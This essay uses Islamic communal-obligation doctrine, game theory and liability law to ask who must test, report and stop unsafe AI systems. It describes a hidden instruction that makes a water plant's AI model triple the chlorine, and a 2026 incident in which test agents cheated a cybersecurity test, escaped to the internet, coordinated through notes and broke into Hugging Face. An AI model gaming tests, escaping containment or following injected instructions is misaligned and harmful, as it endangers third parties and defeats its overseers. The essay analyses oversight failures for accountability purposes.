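The doctrine combines shared fault with a duty to inquire. Wahb's theorists held people responsible if they were able to inquire about a need, which in effect changes what each party knows. A company that asks the other nine and learns that none has run the test or intends to has a strong reason to run it. The duty to inquire also removes the advantage that shared fault would otherwise give to anyone who deliberately avoided finding out.

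But asking too early may only reveal that nobody has acted yet. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses a version of the game in which players can watch each other and must decide how long to wait, while delay leaves them all worse off. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. About 84% of the groups managed it, but two thirds of those did so only in the last moments. The water companies therefore need both a duty to ask and a deadline that falls before anybody connects the model to the chlorine controls.

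A reward for acting offsets part of the cost. If the reward is worth half the cost of the test, the chance that none of the ten companies acts falls from 17% to about 8%, without any penalty. The extra reward that Qur'an 4:95 promises to those who fight works the same way. Wahb reports that al-Juwaynī gave another reason to honour those who act, which is that a communal obligation affects all Muslims, while an individual one benefits or harms only the person who owes it.

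A reward larger than the cost would lead all ten companies to run the same test. Jurists had a partial remedy for such wasteful duplication. According to Zulfiqar, they generally preferred people to take up a communal duty that nobody had performed rather than repeat one that had been, even when repeating it was still worthwhile.

If one player is assigned the task, everyone knows what to do. Diekmann concluded that rational players can know this definitely only if they can communicate freely. The game has n other equilibria, in each of which exactly one player acts. If the ten companies all know that the fourth has the job, the fourth gains by running the test and the others gain by leaving it alone, so nobody needs to threaten anyone. For the duty to fight, the ruler did the assigning by deciding, as Zulfiqar explains, how many people had to take part and when the duty ended.

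Assigning the work to one company is risky because the others stop paying attention. Without any assignment, there was an 83% chance that at least one of the ten companies would run the test. If the fourth company is assigned the work but neglects one job in four, and nobody checks, that chance falls to 75%. The duty has to return to the other companies when the assigned one fails, and they need a way to find out that it has.

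People can check whether someone has carried out a shared duty, and can assign it to a particular party, whatever their religious beliefs. A law could require each company to look for published test results before using a model and to keep a record of what it found. A regulator, a trade association or a contract could name the company that must run the test.

In the jurists' version, shared fault and reward depend on divine judgement. The believer expects God to know what she could have done, even if her failure to act causes no harm and nobody investigates. A state can fine every company that could have acted, and a profession can disgrace or disqualify its members, but both have to discover the omission and prove it. If a company thinks it has only a one in ten chance of paying a $300,000 fine, it may take the fine no more seriously than a certain loss of $30,000. The chance that nobody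 acts then rises from about 4% back to 12.5%. Rewards are easier to replace, since a public fund can pay for the test and colleagues can admire whoever ran it.

### When acting first costs a developer its position

The ten water companies do not compete, because each supplies its own town. Suppose instead that the ten are frontier developers whose models share a weakness, and that a developer has to hold back a release for two months to investigate it properly. The researchers' time may cost very little, but the developer may lose customers to the other nine.

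If the loss of business raises c/b from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance that nobody investigates rises from 17% to 78%. The penalty of 3b only brings it back down to 17%. These figures may be too optimistic, because the model treats the cost as money that simply disappears. In a race, rivals pick up the lost customers, so they have a further reason to wait.

If the cost of acting, c, exceeds the benefit to the developer, b, the situation is no longer a volunteer's dilemma. Each developer then does best by not acting, whatever the others do, so none will act out of self-interest. A penalty changes this only if it is larger than c − b. If c is twice b, a penalty of 3b would still leave a 46% chance that nobody investigates.

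It may therefore be more useful to reduce the cost of going first than to increase the penalty. A public fund that covered three quarters of the loss would return c/b from 0.8 to 0.2. A rule that all ten must delay their releases while one investigates would protect the investigator's place in the race. The doctrine has some basis for both, since al-Shatibi expected people who did not perform a task to relieve the hardship of those who did. (He was not discussing commercial competition, so this is an inference.)

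None of this helps if the task is restraint, as with companies' pledges to slow down, because the first company to stop puts itself at a disadvantage without producing the intended benefit.

### When one contributor is not enough

Some weaknesses may become visible only when two developers compare their records. Suppose that at least two of the ten must share their data, at a cost of 0.2b each. A developer that expects nobody else to share gains nothing by sharing alone, so it is now an equilibrium for nobody to share, which it was not when one developer was enough. In the best equilibrium where all ten share with the same probability, each shares about 27% of the time, and fewer than two share about 21% of the time.

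People may do better than this. Kopányi-Peuker describes a study by Murnighan and colleagues in which students were more willing to volunteer when a group of a given size needed more volunteers. But the students answered questions about imaginary situations and had no money at stake.

The effect of a penalty depends on who bears it. If all ten developers suffer it whenever the task fails, one that expects no partner still has no reason to share, because it would lose 0.2b and suffer the penalty anyway. The juristic rule does not blame a person who has done her part. If the penalty of 3b likewise falls only on developers that kept their data to themselves, a developer that shares alone loses 0.2b but avoids a penalty fifteen times as large. Doing nothing is then no longer an equilibrium, and the chance of failure falls to about 3%.

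Whoever applied such a penalty would need to know which developers had offered their data. Each developer would therefore want to make a dated, written offer and send a copy to someone with no stake in the result.

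## How is each person still held to account?

Qur'an 6:164 says that no soul bears the burden of another, and several other chapters repeat this. The second clause of the communal rule seems to contradict it. If a village leaves a dead man unburied, everyone who could have buried him is at fault. A villager may ask why she should answer for what a thousand others failed to do.

### Each person's own omission

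Under the communal rule, people answer only for their own omissions, so "the village sinned" is short for saying that a thousand villagers each failed to act.

A villager who tried to rouse the others and failed therefore does not share their fault, though she would if the fault belonged to the village as a whole. The Qur'an (7:163–166) tells a similar story about a seaside town where some people broke the Sabbath by fishing. A few townspeople warned them. Others asked why they bothered to warn people whom God was going to destroy. Those giving the warnings replied that they wanted an excuse before God, and that the fishermen might still listen. The fishermen did not listen, but God saved those who had warned them.

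The verses do not describe what happened to the people who disapproved but gave no warning. Commentators report that Ibn ʿAbbās, a cousin of the Prophet, feared for them until his student ʿIkrima persuaded him that God had saved them too, since their question showed that they disapproved. They could also be defended under the communal rule, because other people were already giving the warning.

How hard a person must try depends partly on whether trying could work. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazālī says that the duty to forbid wrong requires a person to speak if she knows that this will stop the wrong without harming her. If she knows that nobody will listen, she may keep quiet, though speaking is still commendable when it is safe. If speaking would work but would seriously harm her, it is also commendable rather than obligatory. So the villager may stop pleading with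 her neighbours once she knows that they will not listen, but she must still do any work that she can do without them, including digging the grave if she can manage it alone.

Innocent people may still suffer from what others do. In a well-known hadith (a report of the Prophet's words or deeds), passengers on a ship's lower deck want to bore a hole in the hull to get water. If those on the upper deck let them, everyone drowns. A passenger who had argued against the hole but could not stop it would drown too, though she would bear no guilt. The verse about burdens concerns guilt, so it does not rule out such suffering.

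### Who pays for a harm?

Sin before God does nothing for a widow who has lost her husband's income. She needs the law of liability (*daman*). AbuTaleb and colleagues give its three main rules:

- A direct causer (*mubashir*), whose own act does the damage, is liable even if the act was not forbidden.
- An indirect causer (*mutasabbib*), who brings about the damage through something else, is liable only if the act was impermissible and its link to the harm is firmly established.
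- If there is a causer of each kind, the direct one normally pays, unless the harm cannot rationally be traced to him.

The jurists' stock example is a man who digs a well in a public road without permission. If a traveller falls in, the digger is liable because he had no right to dig there. If he dug it on his own land and the traveller was trespassing, he owes nothing. If somebody pushes the traveller into the well in the road, that person pays instead of the digger.

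Liability usually falls on the person who directly causes a harm, but false witnesses are an exception. Suppose two men lie in court, and a judge relies on their evidence to order an execution. The judge and the executioner cause the death more directly, but the witnesses are liable for it because the judge had to act on evidence that seemed sound.

When several people directly cause a harm, they usually split the payment equally. If three people together kill a man by accident, one payment of blood money (*diya*) is due, and each person's share is a third. Ibn Qudāma held that if the victim died from all the wounds together, someone who struck once was liable for as much as someone who struck ten times. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much each person contributed.

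In a story whose reliability scholars have disputed, the Prophet's cousin ʿAlī divided the payment more finely. A man slipped into a lion pit and grabbed a second man, who grabbed a third, who grabbed a fourth. All four died. ʿAlī awarded the first man's family only a quarter of the full blood money, because he had brought three others down on top of him. The second man's family received a third, the third man's a half, and the fourth man's the full amount, since he had pulled nobody in. The awards total just over two full payments for four deaths. Depending on the version, the money came from the people who had dug the pit or from those who had crowded round it.

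For accidental killings, the blood money usually came from the killer's *ʿaqila*, mainly male relatives on his father's side. Tabassum, Wattoo and Munir describe the ʿaqila as an institution for sharing this burden, and trace the idea of vicarious liability in Muslim society to it. They propose establishing it in Pakistan to better enforce the country's blood money law.

Jurists usually held that relatives in the ʿaqila were helping the killer with a debt and not taking on his guilt, so they were not bearing his burden. This is why they did not normally pay for a deliberate murder. By the same reasoning, AI companies could pay into a common fund for victims without accepting blame for each other's mistakes. This application to AI is an inference, since Tabassum and colleagues' proposal concerns blood money in Pakistan. A common fund would be most useful for harms much larger than anyone's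 fault, such as the 300 illnesses in the water case.

### When an AI system does the damage

According to AbuTaleb and colleagues, an AI system can be neither a direct nor an indirect causer, because only a mukallaf can be either. Liability must therefore fall on the programmer, the deployer or the user, depending on how the harm came about.

They reject comparing an AI system to a small child who breaks something in a shop or a trained dog that does accidental damage. They argue that people can constrain an AI system by building in safeguards, setting a level of certainty it must reach, adding further checks, or requiring a person to approve what it does. In their view, harm generally comes from putting immature or opaque systems into risky settings, often for speed or profit.

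AbuTaleb and colleagues have good reason not to make the system itself liable, because software owns nothing with which to compensate a victim. The argument about the dog is weaker, because an owner can also constrain a dog with a lead and a muzzle. Jurists commonly made owners pay for carelessly letting loose a dog known to bite, so the comparison seems to support AbuTaleb and colleagues' conclusion.

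AbuTaleb and colleagues also acknowledge that even a model's creators cannot fully explain its responses, and that some outputs may be ones the programmer "neither intended nor could foresee". Safeguards can make such outputs less harmful or less frequent, but a careful company may still cause damage. Whether it must then pay depends on whether it is a direct or an indirect causer, and they do not settle this for particular cases.

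The water company's AI model tripled the chlorine after somebody hid an instruction in a maintenance report. If the model is only a tool, the company that used it to run the plant could be the direct causer, like a man whose arrow goes astray, and would be liable even if it had been careful. If the company is an indirect causer, it owes money only if it did something wrong. The saboteur's position is like that of the false witnesses, since he supplied a document for others to act on. If nobody catches him, whether the 300 people receive anything may depend on which kind of causer a court considers the company to be.

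### A physician, a murder and a failed rescue

Classical jurists worked through several cases in which many people shared in a duty or a wrong but the law still had to deal with each of them. In the simplest case, studying medicine is a communal duty, but each doctor answers for the patients she treats. Neither the town's need for doctors nor the skill of its other doctors excuses bad treatment.

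According to a hadith, anyone who practises medicine without being known for it is liable. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century jurist, held that a skilled doctor who had the patient's permission and did everything properly owes nothing, even if the patient dies. In his view, an ignorant man who passes himself off as a doctor must pay for the harm he does. A skilled doctor is also liable if his hand slips and he cuts the wrong place, even though he meant no harm. If the sum is large, his ʿaqila (the relatives who share liability for compensation) may pay it.

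AbuTaleb and colleagues compare AI developers with physicians, because other people's well-being depends on both and both should answer for harm they could have foreseen. The comparison works well for a company that volunteers to test other companies' models. Its testing serves the community, but that does not excuse it if it carelessly publishes a working method for making a nerve agent. The comparison is less helpful on permission, because a patient usually knows who is treating her and can refuse, while the people drinking the town's water did not know that an AI model was adjusting it.

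Murder by a group raises the question of whether each person is less responsible when others take part. ʿUmar, the second caliph, ordered several people executed for together murdering one victim in Yemen. He reportedly added that if all the people of Sanʿaʾ had taken part, he would have executed them all. Most jurists in the four Sunni schools agreed that a group could be executed for one killing. Others, including Dāwūd al-Ẓāhirī in the ninth century, objected, citing the Qur'anic phrase "a life for a life", and would have imposed blood money instead. The majority replied that anyone planning a murder could then avoid execution by finding a partner.

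If the victim's family accepted blood money instead of an execution, however, most jurists awarded them one payment, which the killers shared. Execution punished each killer in full for their own act, while the money compensated for one lost life and so did not increase with the number of killers.

Ten people can therefore each be fully at fault while owing only a tenth of the compensation. ʿUmar's ruling supports only the point that a person's guilt does not shrink because others share in the wrong. It does not show that a community deserves punishment for failing to act, because the people he punished had taken part in a killing, whereas villagers who leave a body unburied may never have agreed on anything.

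Failing to rescue someone is much closer to neglecting a communal obligation, and jurists disagreed about whether it creates a debt. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudāma began with a starving man who asks for food from someone with enough to spare. If the owner refuses and the man dies, the owner is liable. He relied on a report that ʿUmar had made some people pay blood money after they refused water to a man who then died of thirst.

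He did not extend this to everyone who lets another person die. He wrote that someone who sees a man in mortal danger and does not save him when he could has acted badly but owes no compensation, because he neither killed the man nor caused his death. Abū al-Khaṭṭāb, an earlier Hanbali, thought the ruling about food implied that compensation was owed here too, since in both cases one person could have kept another alive and chose not to.

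The Maliki school went further. Its fourteenth-century jurist Khalīl ibn Isḥāq held that a person who could have saved a life or property but did not is liable for the loss. His examples include someone who withholds testimony or a document that would have prevented the loss. Gorgin, Splimani and Azizzadeh (2024) argue that failing to save another person can have contractual, non-contractual and criminal consequences. They add that, depending on the case, the duty may be to try to save the person or to succeed in doing so.

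Ibn Qudāma's objection has some force. The man in danger would have died in the same way if the bystander had never been born, so it is odd to say the bystander caused his death. An owner who refuses food to a starving man is different, because the man might have got it if the owner had not been guarding it. But the Maliki rule gives the victim's family some compensation, and gives people with useful information a financial reason to share it.

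The report about the water is the closest of these precedents to a penalty for a communal failure, because several people had to pay for failing to help. But the thirsty man had asked them directly and they had refused, so they could not claim that they were unaware of his need or had left it to someone else. Extending the penalty to everyone in the district who had water would need a further argument.

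### Which duty comes first?

People sometimes cannot meet both their individual and their communal obligations. Wahb reports that most legal theorists ranked individual obligations higher, but that writers commonly cite al-Juwaynī, his father and Abū Isḥāq al-Isfarāyīnī for the view that communal obligations rank higher. Al-Juwaynī's reason was that communal obligations affect all Muslims.

Some scholars tried to reconcile the two views by narrowing the question. A duty that is still communal rarely conflicts with a person's own duties, because somebody else can perform it. A real conflict arises only when the communal duty has become individual, for example because nobody else is available. Wahb adds that people often misdescribe the dispute. In his account, jurists were comparing the weight of a communal cause with that of a duty that tests an individual, rather than ranking God's commands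 in themselves.

AbuTaleb and colleagues' rule of putting communal obligations first when resources are short is therefore closer to the minority view. They pair it with a preference for whatever benefits more people. This makes sense for a foundation deciding how to spend its money, but it would be dangerous as a general rule for individuals, because almost anyone doing important work could use it to excuse a broken promise.

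Ibn ʿAbd al-Salām, a thirteenth-century jurist, gave a more practical answer for one conflict between duties. If a man is drowning when it is time to pray, a person who can save him should do so first, because a missed prayer can be made up later but a death cannot be reversed. The rescuer must still pray afterwards.

Al-Ghazālī thought that people often used communal obligations to avoid their individual ones. He was writing about scholars who devoted themselves to fine points of law and public debates. As Wahb explains, he accepted that detailed legal study was a communal duty but complained that these scholars neglected their individual duty to live by the religion's spiritual teachings and pass them on. Al-Ghazālī compared such a scholar to a man who weaves cloth instead of praying and justifies it by saying that somebody might need clothes to pray in.

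Al-Ghazālī's complaint about towns with too many jurists and no Muslim physicians was partly about motives. Islamic courts needed physicians for cases involving medical questions, but he suspected that students preferred law because law, unlike medicine, could lead to judgeships, government posts or control of endowments and orphans' property. In another of his comparisons, a man who could give water to people dying of thirst learns cupping instead. When somebody tells him that the town already has enough cuppers, he replies that cupping is still a communal obligation, which is true but leaves the people without water.

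Wahb mentions that Tāj al-Dīn al-Subkī made a similar complaint more than two centuries after al-Ghazālī, criticising jurists for pursuing fruitless legal quarrels while neglecting the religious education of new Muslims. People working on AI safety face a similar temptation if one kind of work brings invitations and grants while another is dull and unpopular with colleagues.

### An engineer who knows of a defect

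Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records. On Tuesday she discovers that the new version sometimes leaves drug allergies out of long records. The company plans to send it to forty hospitals on Friday. Three colleagues have seen the same fault, and any of them could report it. (No jurist has ruled on a case like this, so what follows applies the older rules by analogy.)

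| What she may owe | Can a colleague's action free her from it? |
| --- | --- |
| Report the fault to someone who can stop the release | Yes, if the report is complete and reaches that person |
| Find the cause and repair it | Yes, unless it is her assigned job or only she has the skill |
| Warn hospitals that already have the faulty version | Yes, once all of them have received a clear warning |
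| Hand over evidence that only she has | No, unless she gives a colleague a copy to pass on |
| Carry out the checks her job assigns to her | No, unless someone properly takes them over |
| Refuse to certify the system as safe | No |
| Make good a loss for which she is liable | Her guilt remains, though someone else may pay the money |

The first three duties have the same result whoever carries them out. She can go back to work if she has seen a copy of a colleague's full report to the release manager. His promise to report next week would not be enough, because the system goes out on Friday.

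The evidence is different because the colleagues may have different pieces of it. Islamonweb's *Farḍ al-Kifāyah and the Bystander Effect* describes a form of communal obligation in which the duty may bind a person who has already begun, because each person's action contributes something different to the purpose. If the engineer is halfway through identifying which records trigger the fault, and nobody else has her results, she should finish the work or hand it over in a usable form. The people repairing the system need to know when allergies disappear, and her colleague's report may say only that they sometimes do.

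Her clearest personal duty is to sign honestly. On Thursday the company asks each engineer to sign a form saying that she knows of no serious fault. If she knows of one and signs anyway, her statement is false even if all three colleagues refuse to sign. Their honesty also does not excuse her if she deletes a test result or lies to the release manager. Honesty, like her own prayers, is a duty that nobody else can perform for her.

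She may also sit on a thirty-member industry committee that is writing guidelines for safe medical AI and meets on Wednesday. The guidelines may well be important, but the committee can manage without her for a day. If she attends the meeting and leaves the allergy fault until the following week, she is in much the same position as al-Ghazālī's student of cupping.

Suppose instead that she reports the fault and the manager releases the system anyway. She is not answerable for his decision. But the report was meant to protect patients, and they are still in danger, so she must consider what else she can do. She might go to the company's head of safety or, if that fails, to the hospitals. The people who warned the Sabbath-breakers were blameless, even though nobody listened, because they had given the warning.

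The engineer could suffer serious harm for going over the manager's head. Al-Ghazālī allowed fear of such harm to excuse a person from forbidding wrong, including the loss of health, property or standing they already had. He was much less willing to excuse someone who feared only missing a benefit they hoped for, unless they badly needed it. On this reasoning, the risk of losing her livelihood might excuse the engineer from going to the hospitals, but the risk of missing a promotion probably would not. Neither risk would easily excuse signing the form, since she would then be helping to expose patients to the faulty system.

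If a patient dies after being given a drug he was allergic to, what she owes depends on what she did. If she wrote the faulty code carelessly, she may be an indirect causer. If a colleague wrote it and she only kept quiet, Ibn Qudāma's rule would make her a wrongdoer who owes no compensation, but Khalīl's rule could make her liable for withholding evidence that would have saved the patient. If she signed the form and the hospital relied on it, she is closest to the false witnesses and could be liable even though a doctor gave the drug.

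## How would the duty fall on developers, regulators and users?

An engineer can usually find out who in her company has the power to stop a release, but nobody keeps a list of who can do what across all the companies, regulators and users who deal with AI. The jurists' tests can partly sort these groups by who knows of a danger, who can do something about it, who is nearest to it, who has been appointed, and whether others have already done enough. No jurist seems to have published on how these tests apply to AI, so the answers here are inferences.

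### Developers

A frontier developer is the first to know that a new model exists. Until release, it is usually also the only one that can examine the model or switch it off, even though other companies may have better testers. A communal duty becomes individual when only one person is available to perform it, so the duty to examine an unreleased model falls individually on the company that made it.

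A communal duty does not become individual for every frontier developer merely because there are few of them. If five companies have the skill to examine a model that anybody can download, one good examination by any of them frees the other four. The duty becomes individual for all five only if the job needs all of them, or if each has reason to think that the others have done nothing.

A developer also has some control over how much of the duty it bears alone. If it gives competent outsiders proper access to an unreleased model, they can do some of the examining. A developer that refuses all outside access has little reason to object to doing all of that work itself. Outside testers can recommend stopping the model, but normally only the developer can do it.

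Whether or not a company can owe a religious duty, people have to carry it out. Inside a developer, dozens of employees may know about a problem or have the authority to deal with it, so the duty becomes communal again among them. Even when only that company is able to act, it can fail to do so because each employee assumes someone else is handling the problem.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) Nobody had told the agents to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and looking for ways to cheat. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so hardly anyone outside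 the company could have examined it beforehand.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left one another notes on a shared service, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both in late May |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to agents misusing a shared service during a test | The on-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
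| 4–7 July | The service failed. Security staff took it offline, closed the weakness they had found and let testing resume | The leaders of the response knew about the break-in but not about the notes |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Security staff, from 20 July |

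Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Under the communal rule, missing a warning and failing to act on one are different faults, possibly committed by different people.

The team that saw the activity in May had to act on it or tell someone who could, whether or not security was part of their job. If they sent a clear report to someone with the power to stop the training, they did their part, and whoever received it had to act. The leaders who handled the July failure did not have the information, so any report the team made did not reach everyone who needed it.

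In June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the on-call staff traced the activity to a particular test and advised against stopping it. Ordinary ideas of fault can deal with that advice, because it was the staff's job to judge how serious the alert was and they judged wrongly, whether or not they were careless. The communal rule adds only that, despite their decision, anyone else who knew of the danger and could see it continuing still had a duty to act.

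In July, the leaders of the response closed a weakness, reported it to the company that made the software and had the service rebuilt. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders had good evidence that they had blocked one route, but much less about what the agents had been using it for. On the majority view of communal obligation, a person in doubt has to ask. If the leaders had asked the research teams whether anyone had seen agents do something similar, the people who had noticed the activity in May and June might have answered.

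An investigator could reach the same conclusion by asking what a careful security manager would have done. The communal rule adds more for the May team, whose members might otherwise say that handling such incidents was not their job.

OpenAI also already ran software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied this software to these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring partly by using lessons from this incident. Still, ignorance is a weak excuse for a company that has such software and leaves it off.

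Hugging Face was nearest to the harm but could not stop the agents at their source. It could protect its own systems and warn others, and it published its warning on 16 July, five days before OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July the two companies connected the incidents by comparing what they had found. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. This duty needed both companies, and Hugging Face's public warning made it much easier for them to find each other.

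Some of the agents recognised that the attack was wrong and stopped participating. If AI systems are not mukallaf, these agents had no duty to discharge, and in any case the other agents continued the attack.

### What OpenAI changed, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI has since said that it will clarify who must be told about such behaviour, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. When its monitoring software raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is close to the majority's view that a man should act if he does not know whether anyone has buried his neighbour.

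The alert goes to several teams, so each could end up waiting for another to respond. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. That would help when staff don't respond, but not when they respond and wrongly decide there is nothing to worry about, as may have happened in June.

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in all. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for running experiments on OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very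 long transcripts.

By al-Māwardī's standard, an outside investigation frees others from a duty only as far as they can trust it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR stated that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stood by its findings. METR's openness about these limits makes its work easier to trust.

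The larger limit was the scope. OpenAI chose the dates, and the investigators looked almost entirely at what the agents did from 7 July. They did not examine the events of May or how OpenAI's staff had responded. Anyone who wants to know what the agents did in those few days can reasonably leave the question to METR. But so far only OpenAI has investigated why nobody stopped them earlier, and the first three rows of the table rely on its account.

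METR wants more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that it has called for outsiders to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and to judge whether a developer's planned remedies would work. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the law should force companies to accept investigators after a serious enough incident. There is a good case for such a law, because skilled outsiders are not fully able to perform the duty while they can enter only on the company's terms, and a law could remove that limit.

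### Regulators as appointers

A regulator usually knows less about a model than the company that trained it, and is further from the model's users. But it can require others to disclose information and decide who must carry out a task. It is the nearest modern equivalent of the ruler who organised a communal duty that others also owed. Current arrangements vary considerably in how firmly they assign responsibility to particular parties.

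The European Union's AI Act divides duties along the chain. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and tell the businesses that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the gravest risks and report serious incidents. The deployer of a high-risk system, which can include one that helps to run a water supply, will have to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people watch the system, and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. (The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.)

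This is much like al-Shatibi's approach, because each party has a task that suits what it can see and do.

The Act also provides for cases where developers fail in their duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, examine the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and impose fines. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it would apply to an internal prototype like OpenAI's.

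In the United States, the states have assigned most of these duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California and New York mainly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois has added an outside check. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, the day before OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the intrusion. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and that from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

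Naming an auditor is much better than hoping somebody will look, but checking compliance is a narrower job than looking for danger. If a developer's safety plan doesn't mention agents leaving one another notes, an auditor could confirm that the company followed its plan and never learn about the notes. The same thing happened in the water case, where every organisation had completed its own list. An audit would free others from checking whether the company followed its plan, but somebody would still have to ask whether the plan covered enough.

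An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except mainly for research or evaluation. Under that definition, a duty that applies to training a model would cover one that never leaves the company, which a duty that begins at deployment would miss.

The year before audits begin is also time to train auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that people still have to build the expertise the audits require. Like the village that ought to have taught somebody to swim, those who could have trained auditors and did not will be partly at fault if there are too few competent ones in 2028.

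The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even for the smallest of them a first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that could lose far more by delaying a release has little financial reason to fear the penalty. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce these laws, and an injured person cannot sue under them, so they resemble the communal rule's clause about fault more than the law of liability (*daman*).

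The Illinois law may do more for individual employees. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it creates confidential channels for reporting concerns and protects those who use them. Al-Ghazālī excuses people from speaking up if doing so would harm them, but the better the law protects an engineer's job, the less she can rely on that excuse.

So far the only national measure is a voluntary pledge. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the White House accord of September 2026 between President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for each company to set up internal teams to monitor what its models can do, use independent auditors, and have a board committee oversee the reports.

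The accord points to people inside each company whom others could hold to a promise. But on the strict reading of the jurists' rule, nobody may treat a duty as done merely because someone has promised to do it, so a promise to hire an auditor does not count as an audit. The accord also names no one who must step in if a signatory does nothing, and it leaves out developers that did not sign. This is a serious omission for containment, where safety depends on the weakest link.

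Congress may change which regulators hold this duty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed turning the bill into a minimum standard, so that stronger state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of that month.

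The doctrine gives some support to the industry's complaint about differing state laws. If ten states each made a developer pay for the same audit, nine of the audits might be unnecessary, just as more rescuers are unnecessary once a drowning man is safe. It would make sense for the states to accept a single audit if it was thorough enough for the strictest of them. But if Congress removed the states' auditors and appointed nobody else, the duty would return to everyone able to do the work, and they would have less access and no clear instructions.

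### What users can know, report and refuse

Most users know almost nothing about how a developer trained or tested a model. They did not know about the activity at OpenAI and had no reasonable way to find out, and the prototype responsible was not available to them. The doctrine therefore does not require every chatbot user to share the fault for what happened at Hugging Face, and it would be absurd to say that they do.

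A user may still be the person closest to a particular failure. The hospital staff who saw an appointment assistant giving medical advice knew something its developer did not, and they could see the danger without understanding the model. If nobody reads a report, the duty remains, though a patient or a junior nurse may have no practical way to take the matter further.

Some of the burden falls back on developers and deployers, because a user can report a fault only if there is somewhere to report it, and can tell whether to repeat the report only if somebody answers. By al-Shatibi's reasoning, a company that depends on its users to notice problems must make it easy to report them.

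Users also have duties that nobody can perform for them. CBS News quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, who distinguishes the risk of people using AI to do harm from the risk of systems behaving in ways their developers did not intend. A person who tries to get weapon instructions from a model does wrong however many other users behave well. Smaller duties also fall on each user, such as checking a chatbot's answer about a drug dose before relying on it.

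Hugging Face's users had a small part in the case, because the agents used account credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Those people had no reason to expect hundreds of AI agents to search for the credentials, but keeping passwords out of public files has long been ordinary good sense. Anyone who noticed the credentials could also have told the owners or Hugging Face. The users' fault was minor compared with that of the company, which restarted its tests two days after finding a break-in.

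A business that builds on a model is in a stronger position than someone who chats with it at home. It can ask for test results, run some tests itself and write conditions into a contract. It can also refuse to connect the model to anything dangerous until it has seen the results. One household's refusal to use a model will rarely change what the developer does, but the developer may well listen if a hospital group or a government department refuses.

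### Does calling for action discharge anything?

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Because competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The published version lists 1,171 signatories.

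People could sign the frontier lab employees' open letter without wanting a slowdown now. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it asks people to prepare for a possible intervention and leaves open when to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed widely. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but still preferred having a plan to panicking.

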